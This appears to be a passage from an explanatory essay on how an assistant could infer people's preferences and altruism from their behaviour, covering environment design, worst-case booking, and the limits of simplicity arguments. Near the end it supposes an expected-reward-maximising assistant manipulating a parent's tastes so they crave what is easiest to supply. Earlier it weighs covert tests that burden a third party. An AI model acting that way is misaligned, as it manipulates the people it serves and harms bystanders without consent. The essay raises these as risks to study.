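To prove that watching one fixed pair may not be enough, Bergerault and colleagues use two possible partners who are mirror images of each other. In an everyday version of their example, an assistant plays music on a random half of evenings, and Nadia decides whether to cook before she knows if there will be music. Cooking may be worth 0.5 more to her than not cooking when there is music and 0.5 less when there isn't, or the reverse may be true. In both cases the two effects cancel and she cooks half the time, so the assistant can't tell which case is true however many evenings it observes under this routine. Suppose her flatmates then ask the assistant to encourage her to cook, and it starts playing music every evening. If she chooses by the logit rule with β = 2, she will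 cook 73 percent of the time in the first case and 27 percent in the second.

Their remedy is for the learner to choose, at each step, the behaviour whose response should be most informative. The learner's results fall short of the best possible by an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/√K, where K is the number of responses it has seen, so halving the shortfall takes about four times as many responses. They prove that no method can improve on that rate. Varying behaviour at random is less efficient. In a game where only one of the learner's many actions affected the other player's reward, learners that picked their behaviour at random were slow to learn anything useful. None of this measures how much people care about others, because playing more music changes what cooking is worth to Nadia but not what it is worth to anyone else.

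Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environment directly. For each available environment, the learner works out its best plan given the rewards it still considers plausible. It then calculates how far that plan would fall short, on average, of what someone who knew the true rewards could achieve, and watches an expert in the environment with the largest shortfall.

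One test of letting the learner choose the environments used a maze with three goals. The expert always walks to the nearest goal, so a learner that watches it in one fixed maze finds only that goal. After watching the expert in three mazes of its own choosing, the learner had found all three goals and the strips of lava that the expert was avoiding. Randomly placed walls worked less well and sometimes left no route to a goal. The benefit varied between tasks. In a second type of maze, rewards learned from environments the learner chose scored 71 on a scale where an expert scores 100, compared with 53 for random environments. With one simulated running robot, random environments did about as well as chosen ones.

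### What the tests cost

People, unlike a simulated maze runner, may object to some tests. To test someone's altruism, an assistant has to change what another person stands to gain or lose, which may harm that other person. Suppose the assistant made horror films hard to find for a week to see how much trouble the parent would take for the son. The son could lose his films to an experiment that neither of them had agreed to. Offering him a film on his tablet is much less intrusive, and waiting for an evening when he happens to be away burdens no one.

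The assistant could ask for permission before testing people, but people often behave differently when they know someone is watching. Supermarket cashiers sped up when a fast colleague could see them, and people gave more to friends who would find out about the gift. A parent who knows the assistant is testing their devotion may choose horror to pass the test. The interactive methods assume that people respond to each situation for its own sake, so a learner using them would mistake this performance for care.

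### Acting on a range of answers

When an assistant can neither ask nor test, it can still work out what the evidence rules out. Economists call this partial identification: they report every value that fits the data instead of picking one. For the worker with Ana, every pair with a + λ = 2.5 fits. The predicted effort at a stake of e is therefore

x = 2.5 + λ(e − 1).

If λ is between 0 and 1, the prediction for Carl, whose stake is also 1, is exactly 2.5, but the prediction for Ben can be anywhere from 2.5 to 4.5.

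Suppose an assistant has to book machine time for the worker, and a booking that is wrong by d units in either direction gives a loss of d². The assistant assumes the worker is selfish, moderately caring or fully caring, with prior probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The last column of the table shows how much a truthful answer would reduce the expected loss, compared with booking on the prior average.

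| Situation | Effort of the three workers | Booking on the prior average | Booking against the worst case | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With Carl (stake 1) | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Alone (stake 0) | 2.5, 2, 1.5 | 2.25 | 2 | 0.11 |
| With Ben (stake 3) | 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 0.45 |

Booking on the prior average has the lowest expected loss if the probabilities are right. But the assistant can never correct those probabilities from days with Ana, so its booking of 3 for Ben would always rest on a guess about what people are generally like.

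The assistant can guard against the worst case without using probabilities. If it books 3.5 for Ben, it can't be wrong by more than 1. But the safest booking depends on which explanations it considers. If it also allowed for a spiteful worker (a = 3, λ = −0.5), who would put in only 1.5 with Ben, the safest booking would be 3.

This rule can also be too cautious. A comedy is worth 1 to either kind of parent on an evening alone, while horror is worth 3 to the horror fan and −1 to the devoted parent. An assistant that looked only at the worst outcome would put on a comedy even if it was 95 percent sure that the parent loved horror.

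It often makes more sense to ask, but only when the explanations recommend different actions and the difference is large enough to matter. If a question annoys the worker by the equivalent of 0.2, the assistant should ask before booking for Ben, but not before booking an afternoon alone or a day with Carl. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if every available environment has a plan that is optimal under all the rewards the learner still considers plausible, then acting on the average of those rewards is optimal in all of them. The learner can then stop investigating without knowing which rewards are true. An assistant that only booked for Ana and Carl would be in that position.

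But all the explanations can agree and still be wrong. If half a unit of the worker's effort with Ana was motivated by her thanks, and Carl never thanks anyone, the worker will put in only 2 units with him. All three explanations predict 2.5, so the assistant would see no reason to ask.

### When people make mistakes of an unknown kind

To list the explanations that fit people's behaviour, an assistant must assume something about how they choose, usually that they do roughly what they think is best. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour does not reveal preferences without any such assumption.

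We can split an explanation of behaviour into a reward function, which describes what a person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions, mistakes included. If the planner can be anything, every reward function fits the behaviour. The worker's efforts with Ana and Ben fit a moderately caring person who plans well. They fit equally well a person who hates the task, wishes both partners ill, and always chooses the effort that best defeats those wants, or someone who wants nothing and acts purely from habit. Adding a third partner would not help, because each of these explanations could account for that behaviour too.

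Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not help. Describing a person who wants nothing and follows a fixed rule takes hardly more words than describing the behaviour itself. A sensible explanation also has to specify which actions were mistakes and how serious they were, so it is probably longer. Reversing both the wants and the planner turns an explanation into its opposite and adds almost nothing to its length.

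In one of their examples, a woman is playing poker with a man she would like to seduce. She holds a very strong hand and decides to call. If she judged her chances from the cards, she expected to win and called because she wanted the money. If she judged them from his confident betting, she expected to lose and called because she wanted to flatter him by letting him win. The call fits both explanations, though an observer who could see how she reached the decision might be able to tell which motive she had.

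Guarding against the worst case is little use here. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever an agent does, some reward function would make its loss at least half the largest possible loss. An assistant that maximises expected reward might even try to change the parent's tastes. If it could make the parent crave whatever was easiest to supply, and thought this craving might be what the parent really wanted, it might expect more reward from creating the craving than from serving the parent's existing tastes.

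The argument about simplicity is open to challenge. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that sensible explanations are longer. Similar reasoning would also seem to stop physicists from using simplicity to separate the laws of nature from the universe's initial conditions, which few people would accept. But even if the conjecture is false, the reversed explanation is still about as simple as the sensible one.

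A more practical reply is to supply the missing assumptions. People often agree about what someone else wants, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation. The logit rule is one attempt to write down such an assumption. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried weaker ones in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the person plans fairly well or that the observer knows the rewards in some of the tasks. A neural network then learned how simulated people planned and inferred what they wanted, including when they were short-sighted or overconfident. This could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network's inaccuracies outweighed the benefit.

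Dictator games could provide tasks with known rewards, if money is a fair measure of what people want when they play. An assistant could learn what mistakes someone makes in the games and allow for the same mistakes in other tasks. But Shah and colleagues expect people to have different biases in different kinds of task, so what the assistant learned from watching someone divide money might not apply when they choose films.

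Asking the parent does not avoid the problem either, because their answer is also behaviour. If the parent says they watch horror only for their son's sake, an assistant that believes them assumes that they know their own tastes and have no reason to misrepresent them. Both assumptions are usually reasonable, but the assistant can't learn from behaviour alone whether they hold.
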